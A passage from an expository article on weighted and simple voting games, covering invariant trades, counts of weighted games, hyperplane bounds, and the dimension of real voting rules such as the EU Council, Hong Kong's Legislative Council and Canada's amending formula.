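The conjecture is closer to true when no single player matters. *Large Symmetric Games Are Characterized by Completeness of the Desirability Relation* (Einy and Neyman, 1989) considers a continuum of players in which a coalition's value varies continuously with its membership. If every two coalitions are comparable, the value depends only on the coalition's total weight, and no separate condition on circles is needed. Einy and Neyman extended the result to weighted voting in 1990. In finite games, large classes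 of interchangeable players make the rule close to a weighted one, but not always exactly weighted.

### Trades that start from shift-minimal coalitions

For a complete game, the search for a trade can use the ranking directly. *Simple games and weighted games* (Josep Freixas and Xavier Molinero, 2009) introduced invariant trades, in which every winning coalition has a shift-minimal profile. A complete game is weighted exactly when it has no invariant trade of any length.

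To see why the other winning coalitions are unnecessary, suppose that some weights, equal within each class, make every shift-minimal winning coalition heavier than every losing one. For any two neighbouring classes, some shift-minimal coalition contains a member of the upper class and lacks a member of the lower one. Replacing the first player with the second gives a losing coalition, which is lighter by assumption, so the upper class has the larger weight. Similarly, removing a member of the lowest class shows that its weight is positive, unless its players are null, in which case we can give them weight zero. We can turn any other winning coalition into a shift-minimal one by removing members or replacing them with lower-ranked players. This never adds weight, so the original coalition is also heavier than every losing one. The weights therefore represent the whole game. If no such weights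 exist, the geometric argument for ordinary trades gives an invariant trade.

In the Canadian formula, we only need to start from one coalition with the profile (1, 0, 6) and one with the profile (0, 3, 4). The first could consist of Ontario and all six smaller provinces, and the second of Quebec, British Columbia, Alberta and the four Atlantic provinces. If Manitoba and Saskatchewan change places with Quebec, both coalitions lose, because the first now has only six provinces and the second has eight but too few people.

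Freixas and colleagues prove that checking invariant trades of length two is enough to decide whether a game is weighted if it has only one shift-minimal winning profile or only two classes of players. The result for two classes confirmed a conjecture by Freixas and Molinero. For games with at least three classes and two, three or four shift-minimal winning profiles, no fixed length is enough, and Freixas and colleagues conjecture the same for five or more profiles. Freixas and Molinero note that a game with as few as 2k + 1 players can have an invariant trade of length k + 1 but none shorter.

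There are fewer coalitions to try, but the shortest invariant trade may be longer than the shortest ordinary one. All 60 of the six-player exceptions have an ordinary trade of length two, but three of them have no invariant trade shorter than three. The gap can be much wider, as in a family of games that Freixas and colleagues construct. In one of these, a company has two directors, ten managers and ten clerks. A proposal passes with the votes of both directors and any third person, or with eleven votes that include one director and at least one manager. The shift-minimal winning profiles are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 9), and the shortest invariant trade has length ten. It regroups ten coalitions of profile (1, 1, 9) into these losing ones:

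- the two directors alone
- all the managers and clerks without a director
- eight coalitions of one director and all ten clerks

An ordinary trade needs only two winning coalitions. One has a director, one manager and nine clerks, and the other has the second director, the other nine managers and the last clerk. If the two directors instead form one coalition and everyone else forms another, both new coalitions lose. This trade is not invariant because the original coalition with nine managers would still win if clerks replaced eight of its managers.

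## What share of simple games is weighted?

Every simple game with up to three players is weighted. With four players, 25 out of 28 games are weighted. With nine players, fewer than one in 10²⁶ are. The table below treats games that differ only in the players' names as one game.

| Players | Simple games | Complete games | Weighted games | Weighted share of simple games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
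| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 28 | 25 | 25 | 89% |
| 5 | 208 | 117 | 117 | 56% |
| 6 | 16,351 | 1,171 | 1,111 | 6.8% |
| 7 | 490,013,146 | 44,313 | 29,373 | 1 in 16,682 |
| 8 | 1,392,195,548,889,993,356 | 16,175,188 | 2,730,164 | 1 in 5.1 × 10¹¹ |
| 9 | about 7.9 × 10³⁵ | 284,432,730,174 | 993,061,482 | 1 in 7.9 × 10²⁶ |

The counts of complete and weighted games are from Kurz. The counts of simple games are from *Dedekind numbers*, a page of the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) that lists the numbers of monotone Boolean functions. We subtract 2 from each entry because the two constant functions are not simple games. Subtracting 2 from each entry in Knuth's (2007) list, *Number of "regular" Boolean functions of n variables*, gives the column for complete games. All these lists stop at nine players.

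Most unweighted games are not complete, meaning that their players cannot all be ranked. With six players, only 60 of the 15,240 unweighted games are complete. Among complete games, weighted games become rare at slightly larger numbers of players. Their share falls from 95% at six players to 66% at seven, 17% at eight and 0.35% at nine, and Kurz notes that it tends to zero.

Muroga and colleagues had counted the weighted games with up to six players by 1962. OEIS credits the count for nine players to Nikolas Tautenhahn's 2008 thesis. Counting all simple games took longer. Pawelski found the number for eight players in 2021 and for nine in 2023.

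Burnside's lemma makes it possible to count 10³⁵ games without listing them one by one. It states that the number of games up to renaming is the average, over all ways of renaming the players, of the number of games that each renaming leaves unchanged. With three players there are six renamings. The one that changes nothing preserves all 18 named games, each of the three swaps preserves 8, and each of the two rotations preserves 3, so the average is (18 + 3 × 8 + 2 × 3)/6 = 8, as in the table. For nine players, the renaming that changes nothing contributes the ninth Dedekind number, which is the number of monotone Boolean functions with nine named variables. It has 42 digits, and Jäkel (2023) presented its computation in *Breaking the Barrier*.

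### Counting named players separately

If games that differ only in the players' names count as different, weighted games are even rarer from five players on. The next table uses two OEIS lists: a second one called *Dedekind numbers*, this one for named variables, and *N-equivalence classes of threshold functions of n or fewer variables*, which stops at eight variables.

| Players | Simple games | Weighted games | Weighted share |
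|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 166 | 148 | 89% |
| 5 | 7,579 | 3,285 | 43% |
| 6 | 7,828,352 | 244,156 | 3.1% |
| 7 | 2,414,682,040,996 | 66,291,589 | 1 in 36,425 |
| 8 | about 5.6 × 10²² | 68,863,243,520 | 1 in 8.2 × 10¹¹ |

The share is lower because weighted games have more interchangeable players, and swapping those players' names does not give a new game. Eight names can be assigned in 40,320 ways. On average, a simple game with eight players has 40,318 different versions, but a weighted one has only 25,223.

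In *What Semivalues Cannot See*, Fried (2026) tested all 7,579 games with five named players and found that 3,285 (43%) are weighted. Of the 2,645 proper games, 1,683 (64%) are weighted. Duality accounts for much of the difference. It turns proper games into strong ones and keeps weighted games weighted, so 1,683 of the 2,645 strong games are weighted too. Every weighted game is proper or strong, so 1,683 + 1,683 − 3,285 = 81 weighted games are both. All five-player constant-sum games, meaning those that are both proper and strong, are weighted, so there are only 81 of them. That leaves 2,370 games that are neither proper nor strong, more than half of the 4,294 without weights.

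### How fast the number of simple games grows

If a committee has an even number of members, n, we can let every coalition of more than half the members win, let every coalition of fewer than half lose, and choose freely whether each coalition of exactly half wins. No coalition of exactly half the members contains another, so monotonicity holds whatever we choose. There are C(n, n/2) of these coalitions, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m, so there are at least 2^C(n, n/2) simple games. For ten members, this means 252 free choices and about 7 × 10⁷⁵ games. If n is odd, the same argument works with coalitions of (n − 1)/2 members.

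These games alone give almost the right growth rate for the number of simple games. Georges Hansel proved in 1966 that there are at most 3^C(n, n/2) simple games. Ersek Uyanık describes the construction, which sorts all coalitions into C(n, n/2) chains, each growing by one player at a time. If we go through the chains from shortest to longest, monotonicity settles all but at most two coalitions in the next chain. Both may win, both may lose, or only the larger may win, so each chain adds at most three possibilities. Daniel Kleitman showed in 1969 that the base-2 logarithm of the number of simple games is C(n, n/2) multiplied by a factor that tends to 1 as n grows.

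A similar construction produces complete games. The players have weights from 1 to n. Coalitions heavier than a chosen middle weight win, lighter ones lose, and each coalition at exactly that weight can be made either winning or losing. Replacing a member with a higher-ranked player always adds weight, so the ranking holds whatever choices are made. The magic-square games arise similarly. Kurz cites a lower bound by Peled and Simeone showing that the logarithm of the number of complete games grows at least as fast as a constant times 2ⁿ/n^1.5. For weighted games, the logarithm grows only like n².

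### Counting weighted games with hyperplanes

A choice of n weights and a quota is a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. For any coalition, the points at which its weight equals the quota form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. The coalition wins on one side of its hyperplane and loses on the other. Two points therefore give the same rule exactly when they lie on the same side of each of the 2ⁿ hyperplanes, so we can count the rules by counting the regions into which the hyperplanes divide the space.

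This method counts all threshold functions, including those with negative weights. With one player, the space is a plane, and the two lines q = 0 and w = q divide it into four regions. In one region, player 1 is a dictator. In another, a proposal passes exactly when player 1 opposes it. In the other two, player 1's vote doesn't affect the result.

All the hyperplanes pass through the origin, and 2ⁿ hyperplanes of this kind make at most

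2 × [C(2ⁿ − 1, 0) + C(2ⁿ − 1, 1) + ... + C(2ⁿ − 1, n)]

regions. For two players the limit is 14, and there are indeed 14 threshold functions. For three players it is 128, but there are only 104, because some hyperplanes meet in special positions. For instance, {1} and {2} together weigh as much as {1,2} and the empty coalition, so if three of these four coalitions weigh exactly q, the fourth does too. Such coincidences merge some of the places where hyperplanes would otherwise cross, and so reduce the number of regions.

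Several authors found this upper limit in the early 1960s. For large n its last term dominates, so it is close to 2 × C(2ⁿ − 1, n). The difficulty was to show that coincidences do not make the true number much smaller. Saburo Muroga proved a lower bound of about 2^(0.33n²), which Yajima and Ibaraki raised to 2^(n(n−1)/2 + 8) for n ≥ 6. Yuri Zuev used a result of Andrew Odlyzko on random vectors to show that the exponent is n² to leading order. Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi then raised the lower bound on the exponent to n² − n log₂ n, minus at most a constant multiple of n. The upper and lower bounds could still differ by a factor that grows exponentially with n.

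In *Boolean Threshold Functions, Neuron Capacity, and Memory Retrieval*, Xie (2026) closed the gap by proving that the number of threshold functions is 2 × C(2ⁿ − 1, n), with a relative error of at most a constant times n⁻⁹⁹. Any fixed number can replace 99 in the exponent. Irmatov had already claimed the formula, without the same error term, but Xie points to unresolved problems in that argument. Xie also links to a ChatGPT proof of the formula that gives no explicit rate for the error.

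Xie's proof bounds the number of regions from below by counting the points where hyperplanes cross. Reversing all the signs pairs each region with an opposite one, so it is enough to count one region from each pair. These correspond to the regions into which the remaining 2ⁿ − 1 hyperplanes divide a flat n-dimensional slice. In the slice, n hyperplanes normally cross at a single point. There are at least as many regions as crossing points because, if we tilt the slice slightly, every crossing point is the lowest point of some region, and no region has two lowest points.

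If every choice of n hyperplanes had its own crossing point, there would be C(2ⁿ − 1, n) points, and twice that number would be almost the upper limit. Xie shows that nearly every choice does. Equivalently, if we pick up to n − 1 random rows of n entries, each 1 or −1, then with high probability the only such rows that are linear combinations of them are the rows themselves and their negatives.

### Removing the negative weights

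To count weighted games, we must leave out the threshold functions that need negative weights. If a weighted game has k players who are not null, we can reverse the vote of any of them, so that the player's opposition helps a proposal and their support hurts it. This gives 2ᵏ different threshold functions, of which only the original game is monotone. With two players, the two dictatorships give two functions each, while "both must agree" and "either is enough" give four each. Together with the two constant functions, that makes 14 threshold functions.

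OEIS gives the general formula. If a(k) is the number of monotone threshold functions that depend on all of k given variables, then

- the number of monotone threshold functions of n variables is the sum of C(n, k) × a(k) over k from 0 to n
- the number of all threshold functions is the sum of C(n, k) × a(k) × 2ᵏ

For eight players, there are 17,561,539,552,946 threshold functions. Dividing by 2⁸ gives 68.6 billion, 0.4% below the number of weighted games in the table above. The difference comes mainly from games with null players, which have fewer than 2⁸ versions.

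For large n, the number of weighted games with named players is therefore close to 2 × C(2ⁿ − 1, n)/2ⁿ. Its base-2 logarithm is about n² − n − log₂(n!) + 1. This approximation is poor for small games, since Xie's formula gives 45 times the true number of threshold functions at n = 8.

### What n + 1 numbers can encode

We can also see without geometry why weighted games must be rare. The determinant bounds on whole-number weights show that a weighted game with twenty players needs at most 27 bits for each weight and 29 for the quota. That is 20 × 27 + 29 = 569 bits in total, so there are at most 2⁵⁶⁹ such games. The hyperplane count lowers this bound to less than 2³²⁰.

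A simple game with twenty players can have up to C(20, 10) = 184,756 minimal winning coalitions, by a theorem of Emanuel Sperner that Ersek Uyanık uses in listing such games. Choosing freely which ten-player coalitions win already gives 2^184,756 games. A weighted game is defined by twenty weights and a quota, and there are far too few combinations of twenty-one numbers of moderate size to represent all these games, so most of them are not weighted.

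Any other notation that described each game in 569 binary digits would also leave out nearly all simple games with twenty players, whatever its numbers meant. Almost every such game would need about 184,000 binary digits, even in the most efficient code possible. Weighted games are therefore rare partly because their descriptions are so short.

### Rules that institutions might choose

Every game counts equally in the tables, as if institutions picked their voting rules at random from a complete list. Real institutions need rules that people can agree on and remember. A committee of twenty would be unlikely to negotiate separately over each of the 184,756 possible groups of ten members.

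The share of weighted games depends heavily on which games we consider. If all n players are interchangeable, the only games are the n rules that require a fixed number of votes, and all of them are weighted. There are 2ⁿ − 1 complete games with a single shift-minimal winning profile, such as the UN Security Council's rule. Freixas and Kurz show that for n ≥ 6, exactly (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 12)/12 of them are weighted.

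| Players | Complete games with one shift-minimal winning profile | Weighted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 61 | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 511 | 50% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 2,941 | 9.0% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,071 | 1.0% |

Weighted games also become rare in this class as the number of players grows, but half of these games are still weighted at ten players, compared with fewer than one in 10²⁶ of all simple games at nine. We can't estimate from these figures how often real institutions use weighted rules. That would require a survey of the rules in force.

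## How many weighted games must be combined to express a simple game?

A coalition wins under the family's rule exactly when it wins in both of the weighted games [2; 2, 0, 1, 1] and [2; 0, 2, 1, 1]. In 1993 Taylor and Zwicker defined the dimension of a simple game as the smallest number of weighted games that can be combined in this way to produce it. Weighted games have dimension 1, and the family's rule, which is not weighted, has dimension 2.

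### One weighted game for each losing coalition

Every simple game has a dimension, because it can be written as an intersection of weighted games. For each maximal losing coalition L, we form a weighted game with quota 1, where members of L have weight 0 and everyone else has weight 1. A coalition loses in this game exactly when L contains it. In the original game, a coalition loses exactly when some maximal losing coalition contains it, so it wins exactly when it wins in all the weighted games. The dimension is therefore at most the number of maximal losing coalitions.

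A similar construction combines weighted games with "or". Each minimal winning coalition S defines a weighted game in which members of S have weight 1, everyone else has weight 0, and the quota is the size of S. A coalition wins in this game exactly when it contains S, so it wins in the original game exactly when it wins in at least one of the weighted games. A game's codimension is the smallest number of weighted games whose "or" is that game. Duality swaps "and" and "or" and keeps weighted games weighted, so the codimension of a game is the dimension of its dual.

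These constructions often use more games than necessary. The family's rule has four maximal losing coalitions, each with one parent and one child, which would give four games. Two games are enough because two of these coalitions lose in each game. Bob with either child loses in [2; 2, 0, 1, 1], and Ann with either child loses in [2; 0, 2, 1, 1].

### Losing coalitions that cannot share a game

To express a simple game as an "and" of weighted games, every winning coalition must win in all of the weighted games, and every maximal losing coalition must lose in at least one. The dimension is the smallest number of weighted games among which the maximal losing coalitions can be divided in this way.

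We say that a set of losing coalitions conflicts if no weighted game can reject all of them and still accept every winning coalition. In the family's rule, for example, {Ann, Cathrin} and {Bob, Dave} conflict because the trade shows that no weighted game that accepts both winning pairs can reject both of these coalitions. We can prove a conflict by finding a trade whose losing coalitions all belong to the set.

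*Improved lower bound on the dimension of the EU council's voting rules* (Kober and Weltge, 2020) describes finding the dimension as a colouring problem. Each weighted game is a colour, and each maximal losing coalition gets the colour of a game in which it loses. The dimension is the smallest number of colours that can be used without giving all the coalitions in a conflicting set the same colour. In the family's rule, {Ann, Cathrin} conflicts with {Bob, Dave}, and {Ann, Dave} with {Bob, Cathrin}, so two colours are necessary and sufficient.

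If every two of k losing coalitions conflict, they all need different colours, so the dimension is at least k. Kurz and Napel (2015), in *Dimension of the Lisbon voting rules in the EU Council*, stated this bound for simple games in general. Kurz and Samaniego (2025), in *Simple games with minimum*, apply it to a rule that requires a certain number of votes from each of t separate groups, with at least one vote required from each group and unanimity required from none. One weighted game per group is enough, and the bound shows that fewer are not. One losing coalition is a vote short in group A but includes everyone outside A, and another is a vote short in group B but includes everyone outside B. If the first gives the second a member of B in exchange for a member of A, both win, so they conflict. There are t such coalitions, one for each group, and every two of them conflict, so the dimension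 is exactly t.

Three losing coalitions can conflict even if no two of them do. In the game built on the 3×3 magic square, the rows win and the columns lose. The three columns conflict because they contain the same players as the three rows, but any two columns can lose in the same weighted game. Such a game keeps the earlier quota of 315 and the earlier weights, 100 plus each player's number, except that the weights of players 3, 5 and 7, who make up the middle row, are changed.

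| Game | Player 3 | Player 5 | Player 7 | Columns that lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 102.9 | 104.9 | 107.2 | {3,4,8} and {1,5,9} |
| Second | 103.2 | 104.9 | 106.9 | {1,5,9} and {2,6,7} |

In both games, the rows still weigh 315 and both diagonals weigh 314.9. The changes are too small to alter whether a coalition wins unless it weighed exactly 315 before. A coalition therefore wins the magic-square game exactly when it wins both of these games. The magic-square game has dimension 2, although its shortest trade has length three.

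### How large the dimension can be

In the earlier game with ten pairs of players, a coalition wins if it includes both members of some pair. The game's codimension is at most 10, because it is the "or" of ten weighted games, but its dimension is 512.

Each of the 1,024 maximal losing coalitions contains one player from each pair. If two of them differ in at least two pairs, the first can give the second its member of one such pair in exchange for the second's member of another. Each coalition then contains a complete pair and wins, so the two conflict. If we call one member of each pair "left" and the other "right", 512 of the maximal losing coalitions have an even number of left members. Any two of these differ in at least two pairs, so each needs a different game.

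Combining 512 games is enough because the maximal losing coalitions can be matched so that the two in each match differ only in which member of the first pair they contain. Both lose in a single weighted game with a quota of 2, where each member of the first pair has weight 1, the players in both coalitions have weight 0, and everyone else has weight 2. Each of the two coalitions has a total weight of 1, while every complete pair has a total weight of 2 and therefore wins.

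The same argument gives dimension 2ᵏ⁻¹ for a game with k pairs. Taylor and Zwicker had already found a family of games whose dimension grows at this rate. *On the Construction of High Dimensional Simple Games* (Olsen, Kurz and Molinero, 2016) calculates the exact dimension of those games and identifies an error in a 2008 paper that studied the same games under different player names. With six players, the 2008 argument would give a dimension of at least 10, but the true value is 4.

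Olsen and colleagues also found games whose dimension grows much faster, using codes that correct errors in transmitted data. With eight players, one such code gives fourteen four-player coalitions, any two of which share at most two players. In the resulting game, a coalition loses exactly when one of these fourteen contains it. If two of the fourteen exchange one player each, each new coalition shares three players with an old one, so it is not among the fourteen and must win. Every two of the fourteen therefore conflict, and the dimension is 14.

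For larger games, we need many coalitions of half the players such that no two differ by a single exchange. We can find them by numbering the players from 1 to n and grouping all coalitions of half the players by the remainder when we divide the sum of their members' numbers by n. A single exchange changes the remainder, so no two coalitions in the same group differ by one exchange. There are n remainders, so some group contains at least C(n, n/2)/n coalitions. With twenty players, this gives a game with a dimension of at least 9,238. No game with twenty players has a dimension above 184,756, the largest possible number of maximal losing coalitions.

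Calculating the dimension is hard even when we already have a short combination. Deĭneko and Woeginger proved in 2006 that, given k weighted games, deciding whether their "and" has dimension exactly k is NP-hard. Checking a proposed combination can also be difficult, because deciding whether two weighted games are the same is co-NP-complete, as Ley and Merkert note.

### When the players can be ranked

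A complete game can also have a large dimension. *Growth of Dimension in Complete Simple Games* (O'Dwyer and Slinko, 2016) studies games that can be described as a firm with d directors and 2d managers, where a proposal passes with the support of two directors or any four people. Suppose everyone is divided into d teams of one director and two managers. Each team loses, but if one team gives another its director in exchange for two managers, both win. The swap doesn't change the two teams' combined weight, so no single weighted game in the combination can make both original teams lose. Each team therefore needs its own weighted game, and the dimension is at least d.

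To get exponential growth, O'Dwyer and Slinko increase the number of ranks. Suppose the top rank has three people and each of nine lower ranks has six. A proposal passes if, for some number i, at least 2i people from the top i ranks support it. A coalition with one person from the top rank and two from every other rank has only 2i − 1 people in the top i ranks, so it loses by one vote at every level.

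We now split each lower rank into three fixed pairs. We can form 3⁹ = 19,683 coalitions, each with one person from the top rank and one of these pairs from each lower rank, by choosing freely in nine ranks and letting those choices determine the pair in the tenth. As with a check digit, we can do this so that any two coalitions differ in at least two ranks. One coalition can then give the other a pair from the lower of these ranks in exchange for one person from the higher. After this trade, each coalition reaches one of the thresholds, so the two conflict. This firm has 57 people and a dimension of at least 19,683, but its codimension is at most 10, since a separate weighted game can test each threshold.

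The dual game has dimension at most 10 and codimension at least 19,683. One open problem listed in *Dimension and codimension of simple games* (2016) was to find complete games with a small dimension and a large codimension, or the reverse.

Ranked games also show that interchangeable players sometimes need different weights. Suppose a committee of two directors and five managers can pass a proposal with both directors or with any five people. If every director has weight a, every manager has weight b, and the quota is q, then 2a ≥ q and 5b ≥ q. Adding half of each inequality gives a + 2.5b ≥ q, so one director and three managers would also win. This coalition should lose, but no combination of weighted games with equal weights for interchangeable players, however large, can exclude it without also excluding a coalition that should win.

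The problem disappears if each director has the larger weight in one of the two games. The rule is the "and" of [10; 8, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2] and [10; 3, 8, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2], so it has dimension 2. In a single weighted game, we can always average the weights of interchangeable players without changing which coalitions win, but in a combination, averaging can change the result. O'Dwyer and Slinko point out that Freixas and Puente overlooked this in an earlier proof about the dimension of complete games.

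### Legislatures with dimension 2 or 3

Most real voting rules whose dimension researchers have calculated have a small one.

| Rule | Dimension |
|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 1 |
| US federal legislature | 2 |
| Canada's amending formula | 2 |
| Hong Kong Legislative Council, with 70 members | 3 |
| EU Council under the Treaty of Nice | 3 |
| EU Council under the Treaty of Lisbon, with 28 members | 8 |

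The Canadian formula is already an "and" of two weighted games, one that counts provinces and one that counts people. The US rule also reduces to two, despite the veto, the override and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. In the House game, each representative has weight 1, the president has weight 72 and the quota is 290. In the Senate game, each senator has weight 2, the vice president has weight 1, the president has weight 33 and the quota is 134. Reaching the quotas takes two-thirds majorities without the president but only ordinary majorities with the president, and the vice president's weight is just enough to break a tie.

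Taylor wrote in 1995 that he knew of no real voting system with dimension 3 or more. Josep Freixas found one in 2004, the EU Council's rule under the Treaty of Nice, where each state had three different weights and a proposal had to reach three quotas.

Cheung and Ng (2014), in *A Three-Dimensional Voting System in Hong Kong*, found another. Geographical constituencies then elected 35 members of the Legislative Council, and functional constituencies, such as business sectors and professions, elected the other 35. A government bill needed a majority of the whole council, while a member's bill needed a majority in each half. To describe this as a simple game, Cheung and Ng treat the government as an extra player that supports its own bills and opposes all others.

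Three weighted games are enough. One counts the members and requires 36 of them. The other two require 18 votes from one half of the council, but give the government weight 18, so its own bills pass these tests automatically. Three losing coalitions show that two games are too few:

- all 35 geographical members and 17 functional members, without the government
- all 35 functional members and 17 geographical members, without the government
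- the government, 18 geographical members and 17 functional members, at least one of whom is not in the first coalition

The two coalitions without the government both win if one gives the other a geographical member in exchange for a functional one. The coalition with the government is one member short of winning. If it gives either of the other coalitions the member needed for a majority in that coalition's weaker half, and takes two members of the stronger half in return, both win. Every two of the three coalitions therefore conflict.

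### The EU Council's rule

Each member state has one seat on the Council of the European Union. Under the Treaty of Lisbon's voting rules, which took effect in November 2014, a proposal normally passes if at least 55% of the states support it and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. It also passes if all but at most three states support it. With 28 members, the first rule requires at least 16 states and the second at least 25.

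The states can be ranked by population, so the game is complete, but one trade shows that it is not weighted. Coalition A gives Cyprus and Luxembourg to coalition B in exchange for Germany. The figures below use populations on 1 January 2014.

| Coalition | Members | States | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before | the 15 largest states except Germany, with Cyprus and Luxembourg | 16 | 75.9% | wins |
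| B before | all except Italy, Spain, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta | 23 | 78.5% | wins |
| A after | the 15 largest states | 15 | 91.6% | loses |
| B after | all except Germany, Italy, Spain and Malta | 24 | 62.9% | loses |

As with Canada's formula, A ends up with too few members and B with too few people. The trade would work just as well without the provision that lets a coalition of all but three states win. The rule would then be an "and" of two weighted games and have dimension 2.

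The provision for all but three states keeps three large states from blocking a proposal on their own. It matters only if the three opponents have more than 35% of the population. In 2014 there were ten such groups of three, all from the six largest states: Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy, Spain and Poland. Germany belonged to nine, and the tenth was France, the United Kingdom and Italy. The provision adds ten winning coalitions to the existing 30,340,708, but it raises the dimension from 2 to 8.

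The reason is that these ten coalitions take part in many trades. All the states except France, the United Kingdom, Poland and Hungary have 64.8% of the population, and all except Germany, France, Belgium, Czechia and Sweden have 64.9%. Both coalitions lose. Suppose the first gives Germany to the second in return for Poland and Hungary. The second coalition now has 71.3% of the population and wins. The first has only 58.4%, but it also wins under the special provision because it has 25 members.

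### From 13,368 games to eight

The rule has 8,248,125 minimal winning coalitions and 7,179,233 maximal losing ones, so the basic construction gives an upper limit of more than seven million games. Kurz and Napel reduced this to 13,368 by searching for weighted games that each reject many losing coalitions. Ten of their games reject more than half of the 60,691 losing coalitions that would win if any other state joined or if a larger state replaced a smaller member, but the rest were much harder to group together.

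To find a lower limit on the dimension, Kurz and Napel searched 4,533 losing coalitions with 23 or 24 members. They found more than 24 million sets of six in which every two coalitions conflict, but no such set of seven. The coalition of the 15 largest states conflicts with all six coalitions in one of these sets, so the dimension is at least 7. They challenged other researchers to find the exact value.

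Chen, Cheung and Ng (2019), in *An upper bound on the dimension of the voting system*, reduced the upper limit to 24. They noticed that the ten extra winning coalitions all include the 22 smaller states, because any three states that could otherwise block a proposal must be among the six largest. This suggests using 22 weighted games, one for each smaller state. In each game, the weights are the populations and the quota is 65% of the total, but the game's small state gets a bonus of about 33.3 million. The bonus is just large enough for all ten extra coalitions to win in every game.

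A coalition that fails the population test and lacks some small state gets no bonus in that state's game, so it loses there. A coalition with all 22 small states should win if it has three or more of the large states. If it has only two, it loses in these games even with the bonus, unless the two are Germany and France. One extra game, which requires at least one of the other four large states, makes that coalition lose. Adding the game that requires 16 states gives 22 + 1 + 1 = 24 games.

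Kober and Weltge then raised the lower limit to 8. None of the sets of coalitions they examined contained eight in which every two conflict, so they also used five sets of three coalitions that conflict as a whole, although no two in a set conflict. Their proof needs only fifteen losing coalitions and gives each a number of points. Coalitions that a single game can reject together have at most one point in total, except for one set of three that all lack Germany and Italy. The fifteen coalitions have 7.5 points in total, so seven games can be enough only if one of them rejects that set. In that case, a second allocation gives those three coalitions no points and the others 6⅓ points in total, which is too many for the remaining six games.

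In November 2026, Ley and Merkert found eight weighted games that express the rule, so its dimension with the 2014 populations is exactly 8. One of the games requires at least 16 states. In the other seven, each of the 22 smaller states has its population as its weight, and only the quota and the weights of the six largest states need to be chosen. The table gives these numbers in millions, rounded to one decimal place.

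| Game | Quota | Germany | France | UK | Italy | Spain | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 241.9 | 80.8 | 65.9 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| 3 | 221.5 | 80.8 | 0 | 35.6 | 60.8 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| 4 | 182.3 | 80.8 | 0 | 64.3 | 0 | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 278.0 | 80.8 | 46.5 | 46.1 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 38.5 |
| 6 | 235.3 | 0 | 52.1 | 64.3 | 60.8 | 46.5 | 38.5 |
| 7 | 184.7 | 0 | 65.9 | 0 | 60.8 | 46.5 | 38.5 |
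| 8 | 188.2 | 0 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 0 | 46.5 | 38.5 |

Fixing the weights of the smaller states makes the problem much smaller. The six largest states form only 64 groups, including the empty one. Once we know which of them belong to a coalition with at least 16 members, only the total population of its smaller members matters.

A coalition whose only large members are Italy, Spain and Poland wins only if it includes all 22 smaller states, which have 150,685,650 people. Without Malta, the smallest of them, the other 21 have 150,260,266 people and the coalition loses. The exact quota of game 2 is 241,861,457 and the three large states weigh 30,533,730 each, so the smaller states must contribute at least 241,861,457 − 3 × 30,533,730 = 150,260,267. All 22 together meet this requirement, but without Malta they fall short by one.

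For each group of large states, no game may require more from the smaller members than the rule does, and there must be at least one game in which every losing coalition of 16 or more states also loses. Ley and Merkert found that the second condition only needs to be checked for 54 of the 64 groups. They then solved a colouring problem, in which groups of large states can have the same colour if one set of weights and one quota work for all of them. A computer took less than ten seconds to find a solution with seven colours, which gives games 2 to 8.

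This method does not always find the smallest number of games. Ley and Merkert give a seven-player example of dimension 2 in which any combination that includes the simple count of members needs three games. But for the EU Council, the method's result equals the lower limit, so no combination uses fewer games.

### The Council without the United Kingdom

The Council now has 27 members, and a proposal needs either 15 states with 65% of the population or at least 24 states. Chen and colleagues used the 2018 populations to estimate the dimension if the United Kingdom left. They found eight losing coalitions that all conflict with one another, so the dimension is at least 8. Their upper limit, however, rose from 25 with the 28 members of 2018 to 1,362 without the United Kingdom.

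The limit rose because many more states can now belong to a group of three with over 35% of the population. In 2018 Germany and France together had 33.6% of the population of the 27 remaining members, and adding any one of the next thirteen states, from Italy to Bulgaria, would have taken them past 35%. Fifteen states could therefore belong to such a group, compared with six in 2014, so the construction with one bonus per smaller state left many more losing coalitions to exclude separately. Ley and Merkert's method would also involve 2¹⁵ = 32,768 groups of large states instead of 64. The exact dimension for 27 members is still unknown, and it may change as populations do.

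### Mixing "and" with "or"

The treaty describes the Council's rule with only three weighted games. A proposal passes if it wins in both the game that counts states and the game that counts people, or in the game that requires all but three states. The Boolean dimension of a simple game is the smallest number of weighted games, counting repeats, in a formula that expresses it using "and" and "or". Kurz and Napel proved that the Boolean dimension of the Council's rule is exactly three. With the 2014 populations, the rule needs eight weighted games if the formula uses only "and", and at least 2,000 if it uses only "or".

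A game and its dual can have very different dimensions, but a mixed formula for one can be turned into a formula of the same length for the other by swapping "and" and "or" throughout and replacing each weighted game with its dual. For example, the game with ten pairs and its dual both have formulas with ten weighted games, although one has dimension 512 and the other dimension 10.

Most simple games still need very long formulas. With twenty players, there are at most 2³²⁰ weighted games, so there are fewer than 2³²³ᵐ formulas that use m of them, even counting every arrangement of "and", "or" and brackets. There are at least 2^184,756 simple games, far more than formulas with 570 or fewer weighted games can express, so nearly all simple games need more than 570.

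O'Dwyer and Slinko ask what we can say about the Boolean dimension of complete games. The same counting argument partly answers this. Complete games outnumber weighted games by so much that most of them must have a Boolean dimension that grows exponentially with the number of players, even though all the players can be ranked.

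## How far can a simple game be from a weighted one?

The magic-square game is not weighted, but it comes close. It is what Taylor and Zwicker call roughly weighted, which means that there are non-negative weights and a positive quota such that every coalition above the quota wins and every coalition below it loses, while coalitions exactly at the quota may do either. The family's rule is also roughly weighted, with weight 1 for each of the four people and a quota of 2. So is the rule of the firm in which two partners and four associates need three votes, including a partner's, with weight 2 for each partner, weight 1 for each associate, and a quota of 4.

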